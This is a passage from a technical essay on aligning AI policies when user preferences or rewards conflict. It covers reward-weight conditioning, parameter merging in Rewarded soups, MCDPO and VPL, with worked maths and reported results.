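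"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" also compared MAML with two other policies. One received the direction as an input and served as an upper bound on performance. The other was trained on both directions without a label and then fine-tuned. MAML adapted much faster than the policy trained without a label. On some of the tasks, fine-tuning that policy worked less well than starting from random weights.

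*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) describes the running benchmark as simplistic because it has only two tasks. That objection is fair for a test of general adaptation, but two opposed tasks are enough here. A more relevant problem is that the average can hide a lopsided result. In experiments in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018), the half-cheetah's starting policy was already much better at running backwards, and adaptation improved backward running much less than forward running. A four-legged robot trained in the same way did not have this bias.

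### Conditioning on reward weights

When users care about several qualities to different degrees, the label can be the reward weights. During training, the system draws a weight w, shows it to the policy and scores the response by wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂. After training, a user or developer sets w.

If the rewards are exactly opposed, the weighted sum is (2w − 1)R₁. The best policy always follows R₂ when w is below one half and R₁ when it is above. Suppose the system draws w uniformly and the logit gap is e(2w − 1). At an even split, the gradient on e is

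0.5 × E[(2w − 1)²] = 1/6.

This gradient is one third the size of the gradient with two fixed labels, because the opposing rewards nearly cancel when the weight w is close to one half. If w is not part of the policy's input, the policy is again trained on the averaged reward.

### Merging separately trained policies

A developer could instead train a separate policy for every set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, object that this takes too many training runs, since a small change in preference can require a very different policy. They train one policy per reward, all from the same pretrained model, and average the parameters. With two policies, the merged parameters are

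(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂,

and the developer can choose λ for each user without further training.

In one test, they trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Varying λ gave almost the same range of trade-offs as many separate runs with different reward weights. They measured each range's distance from an ideal point, where lower is better. On Reuters news, merging scored 0.367 and the separate runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and the separate runs scored 1.186.

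These rewards conflicted only in part. Suppose instead that two rewards are exactly opposed, and that separate training runs start from an even split between responses a and b. The first policy ends with a probability of 0.99 for a, and the second with 0.99 for b, so their logit gaps are about 4.6 and −4.6. Averaging the gaps equally gives 0, the same gap as in the untrained policy. With three quarters of the weight on the first policy, the gap is 2.3 and the probability of a is 0.91.

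Changing λ still adjusts the trade-off between the two rewards, but the usual justification for merging fails. Rame and colleagues rely on the merged policy scoring at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. In the example with λ = 0.25, the merged policy scores 0.82 on R₁ and −0.82 on R₂, while the weighted averages are 0.49 and −0.49. When two rewards always sum to zero, a policy that scores above the average on one must score below it on the other, so the condition can hold only when the merged policy's scores equal the averages.

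Rame and colleagues concede that merging will probably work less well when rewards are fully antagonistic, because training moves the policies further apart. In their image-captioning tests, merging did worse than training on weighted rewards when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a score that made the other scores worse when optimised. But a user who holds one of two exactly opposed preferences doesn't need a merged policy. The developer can run the policy trained for that preference, though this requires storing both policies.

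Merging networks also requires that they start from the same weights. Finn and colleagues trained 500 networks from different random weights, each to reproduce a different sine wave, and averaged their parameters. After one adaptation step on five data points from a new wave, the averaged network had an error of 4.19. A network trained on all the waves together had an error of 2.41, and one trained with MAML had an error of 0.67.

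### Conditioning on which rewards a sample wins

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies conditioning to image generation. Its method, MCDPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of samples without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises the logistic loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ measures how far training has shifted probability towards the preferred sample and away from the rejected one, relative to a reference model.

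If two equally weighted raters always disagree, every pair appears in both orders, and the total loss is

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ).

This loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so the best model under DPO is the reference model. MCDPO also gives the model a list showing whether the first sample wins, loses or ties on each reward. It trains on each pair in both orders, swapping wins and losses in the list when it swaps the samples. The model can then make Δ positive under "win, lose" and negative under "lose, win". To generate an image, a user sets the list to "win" for the rewards they care about.

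The parts of the network that read this list start at zero, so at first the list has no effect. Jang and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage that trains only those parts on preferred images. Performance dropped sharply without this stage. They also replace some entries with ties at random during training, because otherwise the rewards that are easiest to learn crowd out the rest.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was trained on pairs labelled with a human choice and four automatic scores. Each run used the same amount of data. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, averaged over six automatic scores.

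| Method | Training pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random sample | 66.7% |
| DPO | Only pairs without conflict | 78.7% |
| DPO | Only conflicting pairs | 59.0% |
| MCDPO | Random sample | 81.1% |
| MCDPO | Only conflicting pairs | 77.0% |

Conflicting pairs made DPO worse, but with the extra input they were almost as useful as a random sample. Jang and colleagues trained one DPO model for each of the five labels and averaged the models' parameters. The merged model's six win rates average about 65.5%, although they report an average of 63.8%. Both figures are below ordinary DPO's average.

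Four of the six scores also supplied training labels, which favours MCDPO on those four. On the other two, its win rates were 82.9% and 76.7%, against 62.6% and 68.1% for DPO, so the gain doesn't depend on reusing the training scores. On CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, MCDPO did slightly worse than DPO. All the scores stand in for human judgement, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the automatic labels limit what the method can learn.

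These conflicts were partial. The model trained only on conflicting pairs produced good images when asked for wins on all five labels, even though none of its training samples won on all five. With exactly opposed rewards, no sample can win on both, so the user would have to choose which reward to favor.

### Inferring the label from a user's choices

Users don't always state their preferences, and a new user's identifier doesn't indicate their taste. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that infers the label from a few comparisons. An encoder network takes several pairs of responses along with the user's choices and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable z, which is a list of numbers. A reward model then scores each response given z.

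The encoder and reward model train together to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed prior. The policy also takes z as an input and trains on values drawn from the prior, using the rewards that the reward model assigns for each value. When a new user arrives, the system collects a few comparisons, infers z from them and runs the policy with that value.

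The table shows how often VPL and a single Bradley–Terry reward model, both using GPT-2, predict a simulated user's choice. In the Pets data, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. In the UltraFeedback data, each user cares about a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Data | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
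| Pets, only disputed pairs | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

For the two UltraFeedback users, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no clear preference, so the users make opposite choices on every remaining pair. A single reward model that correctly predicts one user's choice is therefore wrong about the other's, which explains its accuracy of almost exactly one half. Accuracy on the full Pets data is much higher, at 94.9%, only because the users agree on most of those pairs.

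In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained only reward models. They trained policies only in simulated robot tasks, using a method that learns from existing recordings instead of policy gradients. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the policy trained on a single reward model went to a wrong goal and served none of the users well. The VPL policy reached the goal each user wanted, with a success rate close to that of a policy given the goal directly. Asking users about the most informative comparisons halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

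A later method, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the latent variable for the user's inferred preference more influence on the reward when the user's choices are clear and less when they are ambiguous. This reduces the harm from a bad guess. For exactly opposed users, however, the natural fallback is a reward that scores all responses equally, which gives the policy no training signal.

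### Wrong labels and rare users

A label helps only if it is available both in the training data and when someone uses the policy. A developer who kept only average ratings can't recover the labels. When the user is unknown, the developer can instead show several varied responses, which GX-Chen and colleagues train the policy to produce.

An inferred label may also be wrong. If it is correct with probability q, a share q of the people given each label want the response it indicates, and the rest want the other. This is the earlier majority problem with q in place of α, so for any q above one half the policy learns to always follow the label, and its expected reward is 2q − 1.

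For the next table, we assume two equally common types of user who answer each comparison according to their type 75% of the time. The system infers each user's type from the majority of their answers.

| Comparisons answered | Chance of the right label | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 93% | 0.86 |

The system needs more evidence to identify a rare type of user. If only 10% of users are of one type, a single answer typical of that type raises its probability to 25%. A second such answer makes the two types equally likely, and a third makes the rare type more likely. Until then, the system should treat these users as part of the majority, even though they want the opposite.

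Rare users also supply little training data. If the policy has a separate logit gap for each label, a group that sends 1% of the prompts needs about 54,000 updates to reach a probability of 0.99 for its preferred response. That is a hundred times as many as it would need if it sent every prompt. In a network with shared weights, the gradients from a small group's prompts also compete with those from everyone else's.

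### When a separate answer for each user is not the solution

Serving a user's preference can be undesirable even when the label is correct. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce people's biases and increase polarisation, and they support personalisation within limits. A user shouldn't be able to remove harmlessness from the reward by setting its weight to zero. A developer can condition the policy on style preferences and keep the safety reward the same for everyone.

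Other disputes concern a single output that everyone shares. Suppose half the members of an online forum want a post removed and half want it to stay. Even if the policy is given every member's preference, it can't remove the post for some and keep it for others if there is only one public page. Either decision earns +1 from one side and −1 from the other, so the average is zero again. The forum needs a rule for deciding between its members, such as a vote or a right of appeal, and labeling each member more accurately does not provide one.
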